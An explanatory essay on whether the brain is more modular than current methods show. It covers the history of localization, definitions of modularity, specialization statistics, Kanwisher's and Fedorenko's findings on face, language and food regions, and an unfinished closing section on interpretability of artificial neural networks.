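# Is the Brain More Modular and Specialized Than Current Methods Show?

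## What a brain module is and how specialization is measured

A brain module is a part of the brain that does a particular job and interacts only a little with the parts that do other jobs. The brain clearly has some division of labor, since damage to the back of the brain can blind a person without impairing their speech. Neuroscientists disagree about how specialized the brain's parts are. Some think the brain contains many more specialized parts than anyone has found. Others think most neurons take part in many jobs, and that the distinct regions on brain maps are largely a result of how researchers drew them.

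The dispute has lasted partly because measurements can either understate or overstate specialization. Suppose a scanner registers the summed activity of a small block of tissue in which half the neurons respond only to faces and half only to tools. The block will respond equally to both and look unspecialized, even though every neuron in it is specialized. It is just as easy to overstate specialization. An experimenter who compares faces only with houses will label any tissue that responds more strongly to round things as "face tissue".

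Researchers have overlooked real organization before. For years, many believed that the mouse visual cortex lacked the orderly maps found in cats and monkeys, because imaging had found none. In *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex*, Goltstein, Laubender and colleagues (2025) imaged about 5,800 responsive neurons per animal in one layer of the cortex of nine mice. They found that neurons that prefer the eye on the same side of the head cluster in patches roughly 0.16 mm across.

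### From skull bumps to scanners

Around 1800 the physician Franz Joseph Gall proposed that the mind consists of a few dozen faculties, each with its own organ in the brain, and that a trained examiner could feel the size of each organ as a bump on the skull. The bumps were worthless as evidence, but the idea of separate organs survived. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca described a patient who had lost nearly all speech and had damage to the left frontal lobe. Carl Wernicke soon linked a region further back to understanding speech. Studying brain injuries like these was neuroscience's early method for localizing functions (Constable, 2026, *Structure–function relationships across scales*).

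The American psychologist Karl Lashley reached the opposite conclusion in the 1920s. He removed pieces of cortex from rats, ran the animals through mazes, and found that their performance depended far more on how much tissue he had removed than on where he had removed it. He concluded that large parts of the cortex can stand in for one another. Critics soon pointed out that a rat finds its way by sight, touch and smell together, so a brain made of specialized parts could produce the same result. A task that draws on many parts of the brain cannot easily show how those parts differ, and this is also true in modern experiments.

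From the 1950s, researchers could record from single neurons with fine electrodes. When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel lowered an electrode straight down through the visual cortex of a cat, the neurons it passed all responded most to lines of about the same tilt, which led to the view of the cortex as a set of columns. In the early 1990s, functional MRI (fMRI) let researchers look for specialized regions in healthy people, and in 1997 they used it to identify the most famous example, the fusiform face area.

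### Five claims that share a word

People who call the brain modular may mean any of five things, and they often cite evidence for one as if it supported another.

Researchers who call part of the brain specialized may mean that neurons with similar responses lie together, or that the part responds more to one kind of input than to others. The two are easy to confuse because Hubel and Wiesel's columns show both, but rodents show the second without much of the first. In cats and primates, the preferred orientation changes smoothly across the surface of the visual cortex, whereas in rats and mice, neurons with different preferences sit side by side. *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a salt-and-pepper arrangement. Recent recordings do show weak clustering over very short distances. Still, a rodent neuron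 can respond selectively to one orientation while its neighbors prefer others, and a low-resolution instrument would register no preference in such tissue.

A stronger claim is that a part is necessary for one ability and for no other. Neurologists look for this in patients. People with prosopagnosia, for instance, cannot recognize faces, and some of them have otherwise normal minds. Selective responses do not establish necessity. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, borrow an analogy from Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson. A car's speedometer tracks the car's speed perfectly, yet studying it would reveal little about what moves the car. One could add that the car would still run with a broken speedometer.

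The same gap weakens a well-known objection to modules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) reports Michael Anderson's view that most sizable regions of the cortex serve tasks in several domains. Broca's area, long considered a speech region, is also involved in recognizing and sequencing actions, and the fusiform face area becomes active for cars and birds. If so, those regions are not dedicated to one job. But where the evidence comes from brain scans, it shows only that a region is active during the other tasks, not whether those tasks would suffer without it.

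The philosopher Jerry Fodor had something else in mind again in his book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the source of much of the modern debate. Fodor's modules are parts of the mind's machinery, and he gave nine marks by which to know them:

- they handle a narrow range of inputs;
- they run automatically, whether or not the person wants them to;
- the rest of the mind has little access to their intermediate steps;
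- they are fast, taking about half a second or less;
- they cannot draw on information stored elsewhere (Fodor's term is informational encapsulation);
- their outputs are shallow, on the level of "dog" or "chair" and not "proton";
- they have fixed neural circuitry;
- they break down in characteristic ways;
- they develop on a characteristic schedule.

A system needs most of these to an appreciable degree, and encapsulation matters most. The standard example of encapsulation is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A viewer who has measured the lines still sees one as longer, so the knowledge that they are equal apparently never reaches the visual system. Fodor thought that perception and language work this way but reasoning does not, because anything a person knows might be relevant to what they should believe.

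Researchers still disagree about whether even perception is modular. People who see one flash accompanied by two beeps report two flashes, and it is hard to identify a single sealed-off system that would process both the light and the sound. On the other side, skeptics have explained away several supposed effects of belief and desire on vision. In one experiment, people who threw a heavy ball at a target judged the target to be farther away than people who threw a light one. The effect disappeared when participants in a later study were told to judge only by how things looked, which suggests that effort had changed people's judgments but not their vision.

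Encapsulation concerns the flow of information, so a system could have no access to a person's beliefs and still consist of neurons scattered over the whole cortex. Later writers stopped requiring encapsulation for modularity. *Modularity in Cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) bases modularity on functional specialization instead, and in that much weaker sense reasoning could also be modular. Some of the disagreement between Fodor and those who call the whole mind modular is therefore about what "modular" means.

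The remaining claim comes from the mathematics of networks. A network is modular in this sense if its elements form groups with dense links inside and sparse links between. A common score, Q, takes the fraction of links that fall inside groups and subtracts the fraction that chance would put there. Béna and Goodman work with two groups of equal size, with every possible link present inside each group and a proportion *p* of the possible links present between them. The fraction of links inside groups is then 1/(1 + *p*), chance would give one half, and the difference comes to

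Q = (1 − *p*) / (2(1 + *p*)).

When *p* is 1, the two groups are fully connected to each other and Q is 0. Q is 0.41 when a tenth of the possible links between them exist, and 0.5, the maximum for two groups, when none do. Q does not measure what either group does. When Béna and Goodman trained small artificial networks with this structure, they found only weak specialization even at values of Q above 0.4.

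In brain research the links are usually correlations. Two regions count as connected if their activity rises and falls together while a person lies in the scanner without a task. Bertolero, Yeo and D'Esposito (2015), in *The modular and integrative functional architecture of the human brain*, tried to show that groups of connected regions are modules in a fuller sense. They scanned 24 people at rest, kept the strongest 15% of the correlations as links, and found 11 modules. The regions they call local nodes link mostly to others in their own module, while connector nodes have links spread across several modules.

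Bertolero and colleagues then took 9,208 experiments on 77 tasks from BrainMap, a database of published imaging results. They used a statistical model to estimate how many distinct cognitive functions each task engages and where in the brain each function appears. The map of functions resembled the map of modules moderately well, scoring between 0.41 and 0.60 on a scale from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical), depending on how they divided the brain into regions. They also tested whether modules depend on one another, in which case activity in each module should rise with the number of functions a task engages. Activity at connector nodes did rise, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.64 for the best connected of them, but activity at local nodes did not. They concluded that each module performs its own function largely independently of the others.

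The steady activity suggests autonomy but falls well short of establishing it. "Activity" here means how often published experiments reported a place as active, which is a rough measure of how much computing happens there. The study also didn't disable anything, and a module could stay active at a constant level yet still fail when a neighbor stops supplying it. Bertolero and colleagues do cite earlier work in which damage to a node disturbed only the connections of its own module. Dividing the whole brain into eleven modules also makes each one very large, so the result is little help in judging whether each contains smaller specialized units.

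Many definitions combine several of the five claims. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, defines a modular system by its dense internal links, then describes the typical module as also specialized and largely autonomous. These properties may often occur together, but whether they do so in the brain is a large part of the dispute.

### What each method records, and at what scale

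An electrode next to a neuron can record individual impulses only thousandths of a second apart. No other method commonly used on large animals has such fine resolution, but an electrode covers very little of the brain, and the type of electrode affects which cells are recorded. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) recorded from face patches, small regions of the macaque brain that respond to faces, using probes that read 384 contacts at once. They found a smaller share of face-selective cells than earlier studies with single tungsten electrodes. They think this is probably because the new probes also pick up small neurons, poorly isolated neurons and neurons that barely respond to images, and because parts of the probe extended beyond the patch. Experimenters using a single electrode also tend to stop where a cell responds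 clearly, which favors specialized cells.

The time resolution of the measurement matters too. In the same recordings, the face cells at first responded to facial features much as they did to the features of any other object. At about 100 milliseconds, they switched to a code that applied only to faces, and the switch took less than 20 milliseconds. Averaging over the whole response hides this change.

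fMRI does not register impulses. It registers changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity with a delay of seconds. The unit of measurement is the voxel, a small block of tissue. In the high-resolution scans that van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs (2026), in *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, analyzed, a voxel measured 1.8 mm on each side, which is enough room for something like a hundred thousand neurons or more, and each picture of the brain took 1.6 seconds. In return fMRI covers the entire brain of a healthy volunteer. The regions that come out of it have soft edges, since their extent changes with the statistical threshold and with what the person is doing. Researchers often go on to pool voxels into the regions of a standard atlas, usually 100 to 400 of them. Constable warns against treating such a region as one thing, because its tens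 of millions of neurons do not all do the same job.

Both methods record responses. To learn what a part of the brain is needed for, researchers have to see what happens when it is disrupted or damaged. The oldest evidence of this kind comes from lesions caused by strokes, tumors and wounds. Researchers can't control the size of these lesions, which are often centimeters across. A lesion may cross several functional regions, its borders may be vague, the rest of the brain may have reorganized to compensate, and doctors seldom tested the patient before the damage. In animals, experimenters can place lesions more exactly.

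Electrical stimulation is a reversible alternative. Surgeons operating on awake patients use current from an electrode to briefly disable a few millimeters of tissue, and observe what the patient can no longer do. In work that Shi and colleagues cite, stimulating face patches distorted how faces looked but did not change how other objects looked. This is better evidence that the patches contribute to seeing faces than any amount of recording from them. However, the current also excites nerve fibers that pass through the area to other regions, so the effect may arise away from the electrode.

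### Two numbers for specialization

Much of the evidence comes down to two statistics. One of them, d′ (say "d-prime"), expresses how well a neuron's or voxel's responses separate one category from everything else in the test. For faces it is

d′ = (mean response to faces − mean response to other things) / √((variance for faces + variance for other things) / 2).

Suppose a neuron fires 60 times a second for the average face and 56 times for the average object, with a variance of 16 in both cases. Dividing the difference of 4 by the standard deviation, which is also 4, gives a d′ of 1. If the responses were more erratic, with a variance of 400, the same difference would give a d′ of only 0.2. For bell-shaped distributions, a randomly chosen face produces a higher firing rate than a randomly chosen object 76% of the time when d′ is 1 and 56% of the time when d′ is 0.2, compared with 50% by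 chance.

The threshold for selectivity affects how many specialized cells a study reports. Shi and colleagues counted a cell as face-selective if its d′ reached 0.2, and 54.5% of the responsive cells in one type of face patch and 51.6% in another met that threshold. About half the responsive cells therefore missed a lenient threshold, even in areas chosen for their response to faces. The result also depends on which stimuli are compared. A cell with a high d′ for faces against household objects might respond just as strongly to hands, but the experiment would not detect this if it showed no hands.

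The other statistic, the sparseness index, describes how narrowly a unit is tuned across a whole list of features. Write *x* for the strengths of its tuning to *n* features. Then

s = (√*n* − Σ|*x*| / √Σ*x*²) / (√*n* − 1).

With four features, such as faces, bodies, food and text, the denominator is 1, so the score is just the numerator. A unit tuned equally to all four, (1, 1, 1, 1), scores 2 − 4/2 = 0, while one tuned only to faces, (1, 0, 0, 0), scores 2 − 1/1 = 1. A unit with tuning (3, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.74, and one with (2, 2, 2, 0) scores 0.27.

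The two measures can disagree, as they do for the last of these units. It responds strongly to faces and not at all to text, so a test of faces against text would give it a high d′, but it is tuned to three of the four features. Real voxels behave somewhat like this. Within the face area, van Dyck and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.23) between d′ and sparseness, and within a body-selective and a scene-selective area they found almost none. Contier, Baker and Hebart (2024) compared regions instead and, in *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, reported sparser tuning in category-selective regions than in the rest of the visual system. Both results can be true, because a face region may have narrower tuning than its surroundings even if its most face-selective voxels are no more narrowly tuned than its other voxels.

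The sparseness index has its own weakness, because its value depends on which features the analyst lists. A unit that responds to bodies and to nothing else on a list of four features scores 1. If the analyst replaces "bodies" with "arms", "hands" and "legs", and the unit responds equally to all three, the list has six features and the score drops to about 0.5, although nothing in the brain has changed. Formulas also differ between studies, so values from different papers are not directly comparable. The version in *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis*, which also runs from 0 to 1, would give the unit with strengths (3, 1, 0, 0) a score of 0.80, while the formula above gives 0.74.

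### Four positions

Some researchers hold that the brain has more specialized regions than standard studies show, because averaging over neurons and over people hides them. Others look for specialization in patterns of activity across many neurons, which a search one neuron at a time would miss. Their model is artificial networks that store more features than they have neurons, an arrangement called superposition. A third group disagrees with both, holding that better recordings show that most neurons serve many functions and that each function is spread over much of the brain. Van Dyck and colleagues argue that specialized areas and continuous maps of features are two aspects of a single organization.

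## The case that averaging hides specialized brain regions

Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist at MIT, has argued since the 1990s that some regions of the human cortex each do a single high-level job. Her colleague Evelina Fedorenko has extended the argument to language. Both think standard methods understate how specialized the brain is. A voxel combines the responses of neurons that may have unrelated functions, and a group average combines data from people whose regions lie in slightly different places. An experiment on faces and houses also cannot reveal tissue devoted to something else.

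Kanwisher (2010), in *Functional specificity in the human brain*, points out that most imaging papers support a weaker claim than hers, that a task activates one region more than others. A region is specialized only if it is also more active for that task than for other tasks, and showing this takes many more comparisons.

### The face area and its neurons

The best-known comparisons of this kind concern faces. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The fusiform face area*, scanned 15 people while they looked at faces and common objects. In 12 of them, a patch of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, was significantly more active for faces. The researchers then ran further tests on the same patch they had already identified in each person. In five people, it responded more to two-tone pictures of faces than to scrambled versions, and more to faces than to houses. In another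 five, it responded more to faces with the hair hidden than to human hands. It also responded more to faces than to hands when people matched each picture with the one before, a task that demands attention to both. The region was therefore not simply responding to anything human or to whatever held the viewer's attention.

Twenty years later, Kanwisher wrote in *The Quest for the FFA and Where It Led* (2017) that the paper had been influential less for its findings than for its method, the individual localizer. By then, her group and others had used localizers to find a region that responds most strongly to places, another that responds most strongly to bodies, and a third, discovered by Rebecca Saxe, that becomes active when people think about someone else's thoughts. This third region does not respond even to descriptions of another person's thirst or hunger. The visual regions respond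 about twice as strongly to their own category as to anything else.

The face area also responds considerably to things other than faces, and critics have pointed to its response to cars and birds. Kanwisher replies that when researchers scan at relatively high resolution and analyze each person separately, no other object produces more than half the response that faces do. Supporters of the rival expertise hypothesis think the area helps to distinguish members of any category a person knows very well. Kanwisher considers that idea refuted, but *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles* describes the debate as ongoing (Greebles are a family of invented objects used in training experiments).

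A half-strength response to objects might come from separate object neurons among the face neurons, which researchers can check by recording from individual neurons with electrodes. In a study published in 2006, neurophysiologists used fMRI to locate the middle face patch, a region of about 16 square millimeters, in two macaques. They then recorded from every neuron they came across, 405 in all, while the monkeys viewed 96 images, 16 of them faces. About four in five neurons responded to at least one image. Of those, 97% were face-selective by the usual criterion, meaning that their responses to faces and objects differed by at least a factor of two. Excluding neurons that faces suppressed, the figure was 90%. The average preference for faces corresponded to a ratio of 14 to 1 in one monkey and 19 to 1 in the other. The few objects that drew a reliable response across the population were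 round, such as a clock and an apple.

Earlier physiologists had no scans to guide their recordings, and they never found a region of the macaque temporal lobe where more than 20 to 30% of the cells preferred faces. They were sampling across the borders of a specialized region they did not know was there. The near-total selectivity reported in 2006 has not held up everywhere. Shi and colleagues recorded with denser probes and found that only about half of the responsive cells were face-selective. Face cells clustered strongly in both sets of recordings, but the 2006 figure is probably at the upper end of the selectivity such a cluster can show.

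### When one voxel holds two populations

Averaging over a voxel hides little where neurons with the same preference lie together, as in a face patch. It hides more when a specialized region is small, and the obvious remedy is smaller voxels. Kanwisher's group searched for several years without success for a region that responds more to written words than to line drawings of objects. When technical advances let them scan at higher resolution, they found one in most people. It is about a tenth the volume of the face area. It responds weakly to Hebrew letters in people who can't read Hebrew and strongly in people who can, so its preference must come from experience.

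Higher resolution does not help if two populations are intermingled neuron by neuron. For example, two voxels might contain different proportions of neurons that respond at strength 10 to food and not at all to other things, and neurons that respond at strength 5 to everything.

| | Food neurons | General neurons | Reading for food | Reading for other things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel A | 20% | 80% | 6 | 4 |
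| Voxel B | 60% | 40% | 8 | 2 |

A fifth of the neurons in voxel A respond only to food, but the voxel as a whole responds one and a half times as strongly to food as to other things. An experimenter who saw only voxel A would probably call the tissue weakly selective.

Comparing the voxels gives the hidden neurons away. From A to B the reading for food rises by 2 while the reading for other things falls by 2. If B simply contained more active tissue, both readings would rise. A decomposition searches for a few underlying patterns that reproduce every voxel when added together in different amounts. Here two patterns are enough, (10, 0) and (5, 5), where the first number is the response to food and the second the response to other things:

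A = 0.2 × (10, 0) + 0.8 × (5, 5) = (6, 4)

B = 0.6 × (10, 0) + 0.4 × (5, 5) = (8, 2)

Decomposition works here only because the mixture varies between voxels. If food neurons made up 20% of every voxel, every voxel would read (6, 4) and a single pattern would account for all of them. Neither decomposition nor ordinary fMRI could then pick out the food neurons. The answer is also only one possibility, since other pairs of patterns, such as (9, 1) and (5, 5), fit the two voxels equally well.

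In a real experiment, each pattern has hundreds or thousands of entries, one for each sound or image. Sam Norman-Haignere, Kanwisher and Josh McDermott applied the idea to hearing in 2015. They scanned people listening to 165 everyday sounds and decomposed the responses of thousands of voxels in and around the auditory cortex. According to *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations*, a later paper from the same line of work, six components explained over 80% of the variance that was not noise. Four followed acoustic properties such as frequency and pitch, one responded to speech, and one responded to music.

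The music component supports the case for hidden specialization because ordinary analysis had largely missed it. Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022) note in *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex* that raw voxels were only weakly selective for music while the component was strongly selective, and that single electrodes in patients' brains later showed clear selectivity too. The electrode recordings are stronger evidence than the size of the component's preference because they do not depend on the mathematics of the decomposition.

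Other recordings from patients look less favorable. *Speech and music recruit frequency-specific distributed and overlapping cortical networks* compared responses to speech and music in 18 people with implanted electrodes and classified the responses in most regions as shared. However, it counted a region as selective in a given patient only if every recording site there responded selectively to the same one of the two, so a region with a music-selective site next to a speech-selective site counted as shared. The result is good evidence that music does not have large regions to itself, but much weaker evidence against a small music-selective population mixed in with others, the kind suggested by the decomposition.

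### When the average runs over people

The arithmetic of the two voxels also applies to averaging across people. No two brains fold exactly alike. When researchers align many brains to a template and average their responses, a point on the template may fall inside a language region in half of the volunteers and inside a neighboring region in the other half. The average at that point will then show a response to anything that activates either region, even if no individual brain contains tissue that responds to both.

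Recordings from surgical patients had shown how much the location of specialized tissue can vary. *Face recognition in human extrastriate cortex*, by Allison, Ginter and colleagues, describes recordings from electrodes on the surface of the visual cortex in 24 patients. Small spots, whose locations differed between patients, produced a distinctive electrical response to faces but none to cars or butterflies. Passing current through these spots often left the patient temporarily unable to name familiar faces.

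The choice between analyzing individuals and averaging across groups has made the most difference in the study of language. Brain damage can severely impair language while leaving other abilities intact, which suggests that some brain tissue is specialized for language. Yet by 2010 many imaging studies appeared to show that the language areas also took part in arithmetic, music and much else. Kanwisher and Fedorenko suspected that group averaging had produced this overlap.

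Fedorenko and colleagues tested the idea in 2010 with a short localizer in which people read sentences and strings of made-up words. In each brain they marked the areas that responded more to the sentences. They identified 13 such areas, each present in at least 80% of the participants. The areas were more selective than they appeared when the researchers averaged the same data across the group, and only the analysis differed. In 2011 Fedorenko, Michael Behr and Kanwisher found that language areas located in each person responded little or not at all to arithmetic, working memory, cognitive control and music, the activities that other researchers had most often reported there.

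Later work has expanded the known language network without showing it to be less specialized. In *The language network as a natural kind*, Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) combine evidence from imaging, electrodes and patients. They conclude that the language areas form a real unit, not just a textbook category, because they respond similarly and work together. The network now appears to include areas in the temporal poles, hippocampus and cerebellum that older maps omitted, but it still occupies only about 3.5% of the brain's grey matter.

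Even a better atlas may not make individual localizers unnecessary. The Human Connectome Project used several kinds of MRI data to map cortical areas, which many researchers use as standard units. *What is the relationship between functionally localized brain regions* (Rahabi, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2026) compared this atlas with individual localizers for four visual regions. The individually located regions all responded strongly to their preferred category in data that the researchers had kept aside. In the nearest atlas areas, selectivity was much weaker for places and bodies, and it was reversed for faces and words. A researcher relying on the atlas might therefore have concluded that the "face area" responds more to other categories than to faces.

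A localizer has a built-in advantage in such a comparison because it selects the voxels with the largest difference in response. Testing on separate data removes the part of that advantage that comes from noise, but it cannot show that the selected voxels have a natural border, since the most responsive part of a smooth gradient would pass the same test.

Gordon, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel processing chains span cytoarchitectures to organize association cortex*, found signs of many more small regions than localizers have identified. They used unusually long scans of 27 people, including nearly eight hours at rest for one young woman, to map which parts of each brain rise and fall in activity together. In every person, they found small, separate patches linked into chains that run across the cortex. The chains were densest in the frontal lobes and largely absent from the areas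 that first process sight, sound and touch. Most chains were impossible to make out in data averaged across 1,015 people.

This may be the strongest evidence that averaging hides a whole level of organization, since it covers most of the association cortex, the large area outside the sensory and motor regions. But correlated activity at rest does not show what a patch does. Gordon and colleagues matched some chains to regions that respond to vision, movement or pain. Most of the other chains have no established function, and a patch with clear borders could still be involved in many kinds of tasks.

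Studying people one at a time has confirmed that some regions respond to many kinds of task. The multiple-demand network is a set of frontal and parietal regions that become more active when almost any task gets harder. Earlier evidence for it came largely from group averages, which can make separate regions appear to overlap, so in 2013 Fedorenko, John Duncan and Kanwisher examined individual brains. They found that the same voxels responded to arithmetic, holding information in memory and ignoring distractions. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues summarize research on the human brain. They assign formal reasoning, including mathematics and logic, to the multiple-demand network, and they assign language, reasoning about the physical world and reasoning about other minds each to a separate network.

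The multiple-demand network also helps explain the disagreement over Broca's area, which skeptics cite as a region with many functions. In 2012 Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher found language-selective tissue there next to tissue belonging to the multiple-demand network. An average over the whole area would mix their responses and describe neither accurately. Kanwisher's position therefore allows for some parts of the brain to be unspecialized, and the multiple-demand network is good evidence that some are. Its voxels might conceivably contain separate populations of neurons for arithmetic and memory, but fMRI has given no particular reason to think so.

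### Categories nobody thought to test

Kanwisher noticed an uncomfortable resemblance between her findings and phrenology. The list of mental faculties drawn up by Gall, phrenology's founder, had no real evidence behind it, but it included a sense of people and a sense of place. Two centuries later, she and her colleagues had found brain regions for faces, bodies and places. She asked whether experimenters were simply finding the categories their culture had taught them to look for.

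Kanwisher and Paul Downing looked for brain regions specialized for 20 categories, including snakes and spiders, predators, prey, tools, food, cars, chairs and musical instruments. Only the regions for faces, places and bodies appeared in every participant. Kanwisher's group then tried searches that did not specify categories. In the first, people viewed eight kinds of images, and an algorithm looked for common response patterns among the voxels without using their locations. The five most robust patterns included one for faces, one for places and one for bodies. The researchers next split each category into two unlabeled halves. The algorithm still found patterns that responded to both halves of the faces and to little else, and it found equivalent patterns for places and bodies. Edward Vul and colleagues, working with Kanwisher, reported in 2012 that the same three preferences dominated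 a data-driven search of the ventral visual pathway, the stretch of cortex along the underside of the brain that recognizes objects.

These searches were open to any pattern but found the familiar ones. That answered the worry about phrenology, but it also counted against the idea that the visual cortex contains many undiscovered specialized regions. Kanwisher concluded in 2010 that faces, places and bodies were probably special cases.

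Khosla and colleagues repeated the search with far more data. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of high-resolution fMRI scans of eight people who each looked at thousands of photographs. They analyzed four of the people first, then registered their methods and hypotheses before testing them on the other four. For each person, they arranged the responses in a table, with a row for every voxel in the ventral visual pathway and a column for every image, and split the table into about 20 components, allowing no negative values. They kept only the components whose responses to the images everyone had seen were similar across people, which left five. Four responded most strongly to scenes, faces, written text and bodies, respectively, and the fifth, to the researchers' surprise, responded most strongly to food.

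Pictures of food tend to be warm in color, rounded and richly textured, so Khosla and colleagues tested whether these features explained the component's response. After they controlled for such features statistically, the response still correlated at 0.58 with other people's ratings of how prominent the food in an image was. Cool-colored food also produced a stronger response than warm-colored objects that were not food. They then built an encoding model of the component and used it to predict the response to 1.2 million photographs. The 1,000 photographs with the highest predicted response all contained food.

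The food component could also have arisen because the image collection contains a lot of food. To check, Khosla and colleagues repeated the decomposition on equal numbers of images from nine categories. Faces and food each had their own component. Airplanes, clocks, horses, elephants, giraffes, trucks and motorcycles did not, even though pictures within each of those categories look far more alike than pictures of food do.

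Downing and Kanwisher looked for food selectivity in 1999 and found none. Khosla and colleagues attribute this to averaging within voxels. They measured selectivity as the correlation between a response and the prominence of food. The correlation was 0.53 for the food component but only 0.41 for the 1% of voxels that contributed most to that component. There was no such gap for faces, as one would expect if face neurons cluster together and food neurons are scattered among other neurons.

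Averaging is probably only part of the explanation. A correlation of 0.41 is large enough to detect, and Jain, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*, used sensitive modern scans and statistics to identify two food-selective regions in eight people. Other researchers found the preference for food in individual voxels of the same dataset. Averaging weakened the signal, but older experiments may have missed it mainly because they had too little data and too few pictures of food.

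### Is it really food?

Ritchie, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex*, propose that the visual cortex treats many foods as things to pick up and use, much as it treats tools. They scanned 20 people viewing foods normally eaten by hand, several kinds of tools, other objects and animals. They then marked the voxels that responded more to food than to animals, and those that responded more to tools than to animals. The two sets shared about 43% of their combined area in one tool-selective region on the side of the brain, about 36% in the ventral region and 20% in a region near the sensory and motor cortex.

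The overlap between food and tools is more informative on the side of the brain than in the ventral region. On the side, objects that people can handle but do not use as tools produced no such activity when Ritchie and colleagues compared them with animals, so food resembled tools more than it resembled objects in general. In the ventral region, those other objects also produced a strong response, so food and tools may overlap there only because neither is an animal. This weakens the objection where it matters most, since Khosla and colleagues found their component in the ventral pathway.

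Khosla and colleagues never tested graspability directly, and apart from some clocks, their seven comparison categories contained nothing people usually pick up. Their best evidence against graspability is their search through 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, which has whole categories of hammers, screwdrivers and spatulas. A component that tracked graspability should have ranked some of these near the top, but only food appeared there. However, the search relied on a model's predictions, and a model trained on photographs of everyday scenes might be wrong about a hammer.

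A more serious problem came from Kanwisher's own laboratory. In *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex*, Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024) scanned six new people. They used responses to 50 of the original images to estimate how much the food component contributed to each voxel, then measured the component's response to new pictures. It again responded more strongly to food in scenes, and turning the pictures grey made little difference. The preference for food was smaller in close views of surfaces within reach, such as tabletops, and disappeared when the researchers cut the objects out and showed them on a white background.

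A component that responded to food itself should prefer a pizza cut out from its background, but this one shows no preference for food without a background. Fang and colleagues suggest that its selectivity depends on the surrounding context, and it may respond to something closer to "a meal" or "a place where food is served". Their result also complicates the graspability objection. Ritchie and colleagues used objects without backgrounds, so the overlap they measured may involve different neurons. At present there is good evidence for a reproducible component that responds more to food scenes than to other scenes, but much weaker evidence that "food" is the right name for what it detects.

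A search through thousands of images added only one category, food, to an otherwise familiar list, which suggests that a few specialized populations were missed rather than dozens. But the five shared components explained only about half of the repeatable variation in the voxels that responded reliably, and each person had about 15 other components that matched poorly across brains. Those could be noise, personal peculiarities or further specialized populations. Methods that allow many more components, such as sparse autoencoders, are one way to find out.

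### Cell types and deep nuclei

fMRI is least informative about the small structures below the cortex, where some of the clearest specialists are. The brain's deep nuclei are compact clusters of neurons, many of them only a few millimeters across or smaller, so a single voxel can cover a large part of one or take in several. Researchers know the jobs of some nuclei from disease and from experiments in animals. The suprachiasmatic nucleus keeps the body's daily clock. A cluster in the brainstem called the preBötzinger complex generates the rhythm of breathing, and the death of dopamine-producing cells in the substantia nigra causes much of the slowness and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. Many nuclei contribute to several functions, however, and small size alone is no sign of a single job.

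Gene activity reveals even finer divisions in the brain. In *Transcriptomic diversity of cell types across the adult human brain*, Siletti, Hodge and colleagues (2023) measured gene activity in more than three million cells from donated brains and sorted the cells into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters, with great variety outside the cortex. No scan could separate neighboring cells of different types.

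Researchers know a good deal about what a few cell types do. In mice, they can switch on only the hypothalamic neurons that make a protein called AgRP, and a well-fed mouse then starts eating within minutes. People who lose the neurons that make orexin, another signaling molecule, develop narcolepsy. Nobody yet knows what the cells in most of the thousands of clusters contribute to behavior.

A genetically distinct cell type may also be specialized in a different sense from the face area. For example, one common class of inhibitory neuron supplies fast local inhibition throughout the cortex, including visual and frontal areas. It specializes in an operation that many abilities require, so counting cell types is a poor way to estimate how many mental abilities have their own tissue.

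In the association cortex, functional borders do not closely follow the borders anatomists draw by cell structure either. Gordon and colleagues found that their patches subdivide these anatomical areas, and that a single chain of patches can pass through several of them. Patches in the same chain connect to the same spot in the striatum, a large structure deep in the brain, so the divisions they found may continue below the cortex. In 2010, Kanwisher listed as an open question whether the face area differs from its neighbors in cell structure. The project that funded Rahabi and colleagues' comparison of localizers and atlas areas is now using functional scans to guide a cell atlas of the human brain, which could show whether regions with distinctive responses also have distinctive cells.

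## The case from neural networks that the parts are patterns, not single neurons

Khosla and colleagues explained the weak food signal in single voxels by supposing that food neurons are scattered among other neurons. Research on artificial neural networks suggests that a brain could instead have a part for food without having any food neurons. The part would be a pattern of activity across many neurons, each of which also contributes to other patterns. Recording from individual neurons would then never reveal a food neuron.

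An artificial neural network consists of simple units, also called neurons, joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs its task. A language model is a network trained to predict the next word or word fragment of a text. Nobody designs its inner workings, so interpretability researchers try to work them out. They can record every neuron and switch off any part of the network as often as they like, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

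Many of them accept roughly this argument. A trained network's computation splits into parts much simpler than the whole. Any one input needs only a few of those parts, since a sentence about cooking doesn't use what the network has learned about chess. The parts need not match single neurons, because a part can be spread over many neurons that each serve many other parts too. So a network can be highly modular even though its neurons look disorganized when studied one at a time.

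In April 2026 the interpretability researcher Eric Michaud extended this argument to people. Language models learn from text that people wrote. If a network that predicts this text well consists of many parts, with few active at once, the minds that produced the text may be organized the same way. The brain would then be more modular than recordings suggest, though for a different reason from Kanwisher's.

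### Knowledge in chunks

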